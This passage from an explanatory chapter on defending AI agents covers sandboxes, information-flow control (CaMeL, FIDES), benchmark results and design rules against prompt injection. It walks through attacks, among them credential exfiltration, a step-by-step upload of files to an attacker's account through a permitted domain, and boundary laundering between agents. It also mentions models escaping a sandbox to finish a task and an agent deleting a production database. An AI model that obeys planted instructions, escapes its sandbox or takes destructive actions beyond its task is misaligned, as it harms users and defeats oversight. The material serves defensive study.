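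The kernel checks each file or connection when the program tries to open it, so the sandbox's rules apply even if an attacker dictated the whole script. A sandbox is therefore a security boundary for anything its rules forbid. It would have prevented the hidden-code damage only where the protected file was outside the area the script could write to.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why such a boundary is useful even when the request comes from the user. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that compares calls with the user's messages had no mismatch to detect, since the instruction was in those messages. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access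 and outgoing connections work in this situation. It doesn't report rerunning the prompt with those limits, but their effect would not depend on how the model responded.

### Two calls from the office agent

The rules for `run_script` might be:

```
read     /srv/office/invoices
write    /srv/office/invoices/2026
connect  none
```

Suppose the supplier's note leads the agent to write a script that totals the invoices and then uploads the raw rows to an unknown server. The script can read the invoices and write `totals.csv`, but when it tries to contact the server, the kernel blocks the connection. The same rule applies if the script disguises the address or starts another program to make the connection. However, the script could delete every invoice in the 2026 folder, because it has permission to write there.

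The agent next calls `send_file` with `totals.csv` and the auditor's address. The host passes this call to the executor, which runs outside the script's sandbox. Any sandbox around the executor must let it reach the mail server, so the executor sends the file. It would also send the file if the script had copied the raw rows into it.

The office should not also give `run_script` access to the mail server, because scripts could then bypass the handler's list of permitted recipients. Separate sandboxes let each tool have only the connections it needs.

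### Three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory for agents that run commands. It chose them based on its experience of which attacks do the most damage.

1. Block outgoing connections except to known destinations. Otherwise, an attacker can send stolen files out or open a connection through which to control the machine. The team also recommends restricting which servers the agent can use to look up host names, because a lookup can itself carry data out.
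2. Block writes outside the *workspace*, the folder the agent is working in. Some files elsewhere run automatically when the user opens a terminal, so code planted in one of them would later run outside the sandbox. Others contain web addresses that an attacker could change to redirect the user's data.
3. Block writes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the workspace. These files can define *hooks*, commands that run automatically at certain moments, or commands that start MCP servers. Both often run outside the sandbox. If someone adds a malicious hook to a shared project, it can also affect everyone who downloads the project.

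Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that could make Claude Code run code before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, an attacker put a hook in the project's settings, which Claude Code read at startup. Claude Code now waits to read those settings until the user has agreed to trust the project.

NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from changing configuration files, even with the user's approval, and having users edit these files by hand.

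### Secrets and exceptions

NVIDIA also recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's environment and supplying them only where a task needs them. In the cloud version of Codex, setup programs can use the user's secrets, but the service removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic describes another method, in which sandboxed commands receive only a placeholder and the proxy replaces it with the real secret in requests to chosen hosts. A stolen placeholder is useless elsewhere, but the agent can still act with the secret's authority at those hosts, so the credential should also have narrow permissions. Claude Code has no built-in list of common secrets, so it protects only those the user lists.

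Some tasks need an action the sandbox forbids. NVIDIA advises asking the user to approve the action each time, and considers a single approval for repeated use inadequate. If the user permits one connection to download a software library, a later script should not be able to use that approval to upload a file.

Claude Code's ordinary prompt doesn't follow this advice, because a plain "Yes" allows the host for the rest of the session. Auto mode is stricter. The agent lists the hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and approval lasts only while that command runs.

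Asking the user every time could bring back approval fatigue, so NVIDIA's approach is to make exceptions rare. The agent can work freely in its folder, and a short list allows other routine operations. The company bans access to the most sensitive files, and users cannot override the ban. The agent prompts the user only for operations that these rules don't cover.

### Defaults in three coding agents

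The default settings of coding agents differ a good deal. The table follows the companies' documentation from June to October 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine | Gemini CLI on macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on at first? | No | Yes | No, the user switches it on |
| Where can sandboxed commands write? | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace, including temporary folders | The project folder |
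| What can they reach on the network? | Nothing until the user permits a host | Nothing | Anything |

The controls in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* are the closest to NVIDIA's three. Codex blocks network access and prevents writes outside the workspace, and it makes several configuration folders inside the workspace read-only. It also recommends starting in read-only mode if the workspace has no version control, because the user might be unable to undo the agent's changes.

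Claude Code applies similar limits once the user turns the sandbox on, but sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer by default, including credential files. The published list of protected configuration includes settings, hooks and skills but does not mention a project's CLAUDE.md file. NVIDIA counts that file among those that can give an attacker lasting influence over an agent, and auto mode's classifier also reads it.

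The default macOS profile described in Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* does not meet NVIDIA's first requirement. It restricts writes but allows broad reading and open network access, so a script could upload any file it can read. Gemini CLI also offers stricter profiles, some of which send traffic through a proxy.

### What the 84% figure measures

In its October 2025 post, Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Claude Code can run most commands in the sandbox without asking, so a developer who would otherwise answer 200 prompts a day might see 32. That could help her catch more of the dangerous calls, since the testers in Anthropic's later experiment caught fewer after 50 prompts.

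But the figure measures the drop in interruptions, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped. A sandbox that permitted everything could remove every prompt without stopping any attacks. Anthropic calls the reduction safe, but its post doesn't report rates of harm with and without the sandbox, or how many people or sessions the figure covers.

### When the sandbox is off or too wide

A user may believe that a sandbox is on when it isn't. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing or the platform doesn't support sandboxing. Anthropic explains that an administrator can use the `failIfUnavailable` setting to make Claude Code exit instead. OpenAI warns that turning on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted outgoing connections unless the user also enables the network proxy.

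A sandbox may also work correctly but be configured to allow too much. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to this kind of error. The configuration let the agent write to production systems during a development task, so it could delete the database without breaking out of a sandbox.

Users often have practical reasons to widen a sandbox. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Docker, a common program for running containers, doesn't work inside it, and most database drivers can't connect. Users can exclude a command from the sandbox, but the command then runs with all of their access. If the exclusion covers Python or a script in the working folder, the agent can write harmful code and run it outside the sandbox.

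A user can also create such an exit by accident. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. In Anthropic's current design, an allow-rule that matches the command also approves this second attempt, without a prompt. Someone who allowed every command beginning with `python` to avoid approving a test script may therefore have also let Python programs run outside the sandbox.

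An agent can find a gap in its sandbox without an attacker's help. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

The built-in sandbox in Claude Code covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. Anthropic warns that a sandbox rule against reading a file does not stop the built-in reading tool from opening it. The sandbox's list of permitted domains does not limit the tool that fetches web pages.

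If the office agent used this design, `run_script` would run inside the sandbox, but an MCP server offering `search_files`, `send_file` and `delete_record` would not. Those three tools would still need narrow credentials and the checks in their handlers.

Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended work. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine also confines its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. But a remote MCP server runs on another machine, where the user's sandbox cannot limit it.

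Even local servers can be hard to keep inside a sandbox. Anthropic moved them out of Claude Cowork's virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, broke when the machine was updated, and sometimes needed programs on the host, such as a database. Administrators now decide which local servers to permit, as they would with other software.

### Data that leaves through a permitted service

Anthropic acknowledges that any sandbox with network access can leak data the agent can read. A domain such as `github.com` hosts both a company's own projects and everyone else's, so an agent allowed to reach it may also be able to upload data to an attacker's account. The proxy in Claude Code does not normally inspect encrypted traffic. It relies on the host name the program supplies, so a program can sometimes reach a different host by giving a permitted name.

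An outside researcher found a leak of this kind in Claude Cowork, as Anthropic reports. The sandbox had to permit connections to Anthropic's own service, because the agent could not work without it. The attack worked as follows:

1. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account.
2. The agent followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
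3. It called Anthropic's file-upload service with the attacker's key.
4. The proxy recognised a permitted destination and let the files through to the attacker's account.

Anthropic now regards each domain on the list as a "capability grant" rather than a safe destination, because permitting a domain permits everything a program can do there. The sandbox's standard components had worked, and the weak point was the proxy Anthropic had built itself.

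To fix this, Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that machine's session token. The company could not make this check on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other program. The new proxy blocks uploads that use an attacker's key, but the token does not show whether the user wanted a particular request.

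## What if a valid call was chosen by an attacker?

Suppose the employee asks the agent to send auditor@example.com the final invoice totals for 2026. The folder contains two versions, `totals.csv` and `totals-old.csv`, and the older one leaves out a charge that the company is disputing with a supplier. In its note, the supplier describes the older file as the final version. The agent relies on the note and calls `send_file` with `invoices/2026/totals-old.csv` and the auditor's address.

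This call would pass the checks described so far. The path leads to a real file in a permitted folder, the auditor is a permitted recipient, and any sandbox has to let the executor reach the mail server. A policy gate could require `totals.csv` only if someone already knew it was the right file. The employee would probably approve the call too, because she asked for totals and the prompt shows a file of totals.

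None of these checks covers where each argument came from. The employee supplied the address, but the supplier's note determined the path. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system has to consult two records when it decides on a call: who gave authority to whom, and where the content behind the call came from (its *provenance*). Credentials and policy gates mostly deal with the first. *Information-flow control* attaches provenance and secrecy labels to data and checks them before the data can affect an important action.

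### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two common kinds of label. An *integrity* label records whether data is trusted, and a *confidentiality* label records whether it is secret. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe more detailed labels that list who may have written the data and who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, it works out the new labels like this:

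```
writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)
readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

If the employee wrote *x* and the supplier wrote *y*, either of them may have influenced the result. If the auditor is allowed to read *x* but not *y*, the auditor cannot read the result. These labels would stop the agent from sending the auditor raw invoice rows in a file named `totals.csv`. As with the monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger, the company would also need a rule that allows legitimate totals.

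Language models make labels hard to track. Software can trace which inputs affected an output in ordinary code, but a model's output may depend on anything the model has read. The safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of all the model's input. Under this assumption, every call the office agent's model writes after reading the supplier's note is untrusted.

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, are designed to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls. Both build on Willison's *dual LLM pattern* of 2023, in which one model plans and uses tools, and another, which has no tools, reads untrusted text.

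### How CaMeL handles the auditor's file

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A *planning model* reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program to carry out the request. It never sees the text that the tools return.
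2. An *interpreter* runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, it passes the text to a *quarantined model*, which can return an answer but cannot call tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and carries those labels over to anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a security policy.

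For the auditor's request, the planning model might write:

```python
files = search_files(pattern="totals", folder="invoices/2026")
path  = quarantined_model("Which file holds the final totals?", files)
send_file(path=path, recipient="auditor@example.com")
```

The supplier's note cannot add a line to this program. If it asked the agent to email the payroll to a stranger, nothing would happen, because the program contains no such call. But the note can still mislead the quarantined model about which file is final. The labels show this:

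| Argument | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `recipient` | `auditor@example.com` | The employee's request |
| `path` | `invoices/2026/totals-old.csv` | The search results, including the supplier's note |

If the policy requires a trusted path, the interpreter blocks the call. The host could then prompt the employee to choose which file to send, and show her that the suggestion came from text a supplier may have written. An ordinary approval prompt can't show her this. If she had named `totals.csv` in her request, the path would have been trusted and the interpreter would have allowed the call.

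The same labels protect the recipient. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands follow an address that a quarantined model extracted from an email. The address is still labelled untrusted when it reaches the policy check, even though the planning model chose to send the message.

CaMeL has two protections. The fixed program limits which calls can happen, a property called *control-flow integrity*, and the policies limit which values can go into those calls. Without the policies, the auditor would still receive the old file.

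### How FIDES differs

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, doesn't require the planning model to write the whole program in advance. The model chooses one call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, but FIDES controls what it sees:

1. Each tool returns its data with labels.
2. If a piece of data is less trusted than what the planning model has already read, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
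3. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated model answer a question about its contents.
4. The model can also open the variable, but its later calls then count as untrusted.
5. Before each call, FIDES checks the labels against its policies.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential call only if trusted data determined both the choice of tool and its arguments. The second allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it. The second policy cannot stop an injection from causing a call, but it limits what the call can leak. A company can apply the first policy to only some arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

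In the auditor example, if only staff can name the files, FIDES could show the planning model the two file names while hiding the supplier's note. The planning model might well pick `totals.csv`. If it instead queried the isolated model and used the output as the path, that path would be untrusted and the first policy would block the call.

FIDES can also limit the form of the isolated model's answer. Suppose the employee writes, "If the auditor's email asks for the totals, send them." The isolated model reads the email and can answer only yes or no. An attacker who wrote the email could change the answer but could not use it to name another file or recipient. The company could therefore choose to accept the answer, even though it came from untrusted text.

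### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several designs in which the agent commits to its actions before it reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They therefore propose restricting agents so that untrusted input cannot trigger a consequential action. Four of their six patterns show how much a designer can fix in advance:

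| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of ready-made actions and never reads their results | Nothing to the choice of action |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls, then carries them out | Change the values in those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
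| Code then execute (CaMeL's pattern) | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | Change the values that pass through the program |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate a gap in the plan-then-execute pattern with an agent that commits to one command for finding files and another for moving them. Planted text could still cause it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

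Map-reduce suits the auditor's request well. A separate model could read each file and answer "yes" or "no" to whether it contains invoice totals for 2026. The supplier's note could then influence only the answer about the note, so it could not lead the agent to choose `totals-old.csv`. Both versions of the totals might still get a "yes", so ordinary code would have to choose between them, perhaps by a date that suppliers cannot change.

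This makes the agent less flexible. For instance, an agent that answers questions from a database would normally look at the first results and decide whether it needs another query. If the planning model isn't allowed to see the results, the agent can run only the queries planned at the start.

### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates office, messaging, travel and banking applications. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. After each run, code checks the applications to see whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded. Using a model as the judge would be risky, since an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

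Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the planning model and the isolated one. Without label policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the policies, none succeeded against either. The policies therefore provided the guarantee, and the main benefit of FIDES was that it let the agent complete more tasks under them:

| Tasks completed without an attack (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
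|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The averages give each application equal weight. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel because the policies blocked few travel tools and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. FIDES did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, completing 68% of the travel tasks and averaging 16 points more than the ordinary agent under the same policies.

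The result of zero successful attacks should be treated with some caution. AgentDojo doesn't label which fields are trusted, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing where an attacker will write, and an attacker could exploit any field wrongly marked as trusted.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL more recently. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinating agent, and ran 949 attacks in each configuration with each of five models. They used no security policies, so the test measured only the protection that the fixed programs provide.

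| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL prevented few attacks on the two strongest models because few succeeded without it. This may reflect the age of the attacks more than the strength of the models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report, people who adapted their attacks succeeded against every model.

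The researchers measured how CaMeL affected task completion on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment. It reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, but by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. To get reasonable results, the researchers had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model must write code to process an output it has not seen. This is extra work for the developer, though mostly a one-time job.

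There is less evidence from ordinary use. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which a company could reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

### When one agent instructs another

In each of the few attacks that got past CaMeL in this test, one agent copied untrusted data into its instructions to another, which then treated the data as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*.

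The demonstration used three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent returned the applicants' details, along with a planted instruction. Neither that agent nor the coordinating agent changed its plan. But the coordinating agent put the summary into a sentence addressed to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's planning model treated the sentence as its instructions and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

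The remedy is to give agents two channels. One carries an instruction, such as "Send this content to this recipient", and the other carries the content and the recipient as labelled variables that the receiving planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded, and the average task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was 3.2 percentage points lower than with CaMeL in each agent.

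### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A designer who cannot label every value can use a simpler rule, which is to deny the agent at least one of three abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. In 2025, Willison named this combination the *lethal trifecta*. An attacker can use untrusted content to make an agent with all three abilities collect private data and send it away, but this kind of theft fails if any one of them is missing.

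Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, is similar. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The third property is broader than Willison's. Suppose the office agent can search the invoice folder and delete records but cannot send anything, so it doesn't have the lethal trifecta. The supplier's note could still make it delete an invoice, and under the Rule of Two the agent has all three properties. Willison advises against the combination, whereas Meta permits it if a person approves the agent's actions or there is another reliable check on them. Given how often people approve dangerous calls, that exception could undo much of the protection.

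Both rules are easy to apply because they depend only on what the agent can do, but they are crude. The office agent needs all three abilities for its ordinary work. It could read the supplier's documents in one session and send the file in a fresh one, which Meta's rule allows. But if the first session writes a summary that the second reads as an instruction, the supplier's text still reaches the second session. The designer would have to restrict what passes between the sessions, for instance to amounts and invoice numbers, which would require some of the same controls as CaMeL.

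### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Planning in advance and writing a policy in advance both work badly for tasks in which the agent must read something first. Costa and colleagues classify about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its messaging tasks this way, but only 5% of its office tasks. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The label policies block most of these tasks on purpose, because a file with a planted instruction would look the same.

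Most of CaMeL's failures in the 2026 tests involved a similar problem. An ordinary agent can add a step when it gets an unexpected result, but CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program. Sometimes CaMeL didn't detect the unexpected result. When an agent could not find data for the requested dates, it returned data for nearby dates, and the program used the wrong figures.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES also assume tools with a clear meaning, which their browser agent lacks.

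### False content in permitted calls

An agent can deliver false information even when its plan is perfectly enforced. If the employee asks for a summary of the supplier's emails, one of those emails can make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person as planned. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that planted text might also make the model hide confidential details in a reply to an outsider, using characters that don't appear on the screen.

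A confidentiality policy can stop that leak, but neither kind of label shows whether a summary is accurate. The company could forbid untrusted content in messages, but then the agent could not summarise a supplier's email for anyone.

An attacker can also influence which branch a program takes. Suppose the planning model writes code that sends a file to the payroll bureau if the supplier's note mentions wages, and to the auditor otherwise. Both addresses are trusted and both calls are in the plan, but the supplier decides which one runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering* and do not count it as a failure of control-flow integrity. They also acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some of these dependencies and label a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

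CaMeL's policies are also limited because they apply to individual calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that they can't naturally express rules about a whole run, such as requiring the agent to eventually log every file it sends.

### Labels that spread

Combined data inherits the restrictions of everything in it, so labels tend to become stricter as the agent works. In the FIDES tests, one untrusted result affected all of the ordinary agent's later calls, and enforcing the policies cut the average share of tasks it completed from 84% to 42%.

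Hiding data in variables recovered some of those tasks. Another approach is to identify which messages influenced the model's answer and keep only their labels, but a mistake could remove a label that the policy needed. Costa and colleagues also suggest that a company could relabel a document as trusted after an injection detector has examined it. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee, because a document that fools the detector would then pass every later check.

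### Will agents always be open to injection?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, object to the whole idea of separating instructions from data. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command. Whether the agent should comply depends on whether the approval is real, and the agent may have no way to tell. If it accepts such claims, an attacker can invent one, but if it ignores them, it will reject genuine approvals. They argue informally from cases like this that no fixed policy can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

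Experiments show that current safeguards handle false claims of permission poorly. One test used 4,200 pairs of work emails written to differ in one clause. In one email of each pair, that clause falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to act. Two versions of Prompt Guard, an injection detector, did about as well as guessing at telling the paired emails apart. In a separate test, a program that adapted the context of its attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

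When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed permission and 49.8% of the emails without that claim. The 54.0% figure alone therefore overstates the effect of the false claim. Most of the error came from the model ignoring the limits of the user's request, and a policy that denied `send_email` for this task would have prevented the replies.

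The impossibility argument is convincing for claims that nobody can check when the agent has to decide, but many claims can be checked. For example, if a company records travel approvals in its own system, the executor can look one up, so the refund no longer depends on the sender's word. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves call for better ways to verify context.

The argument shows that a strict policy will sometimes refuse a call because the agent cannot verify a true statement, not that an attacker can get past a policy enforced in code. The supplier's note might have been right about which file was final. If so, CaMeL's refusal would mean that the employee had to answer one question about which file to send.
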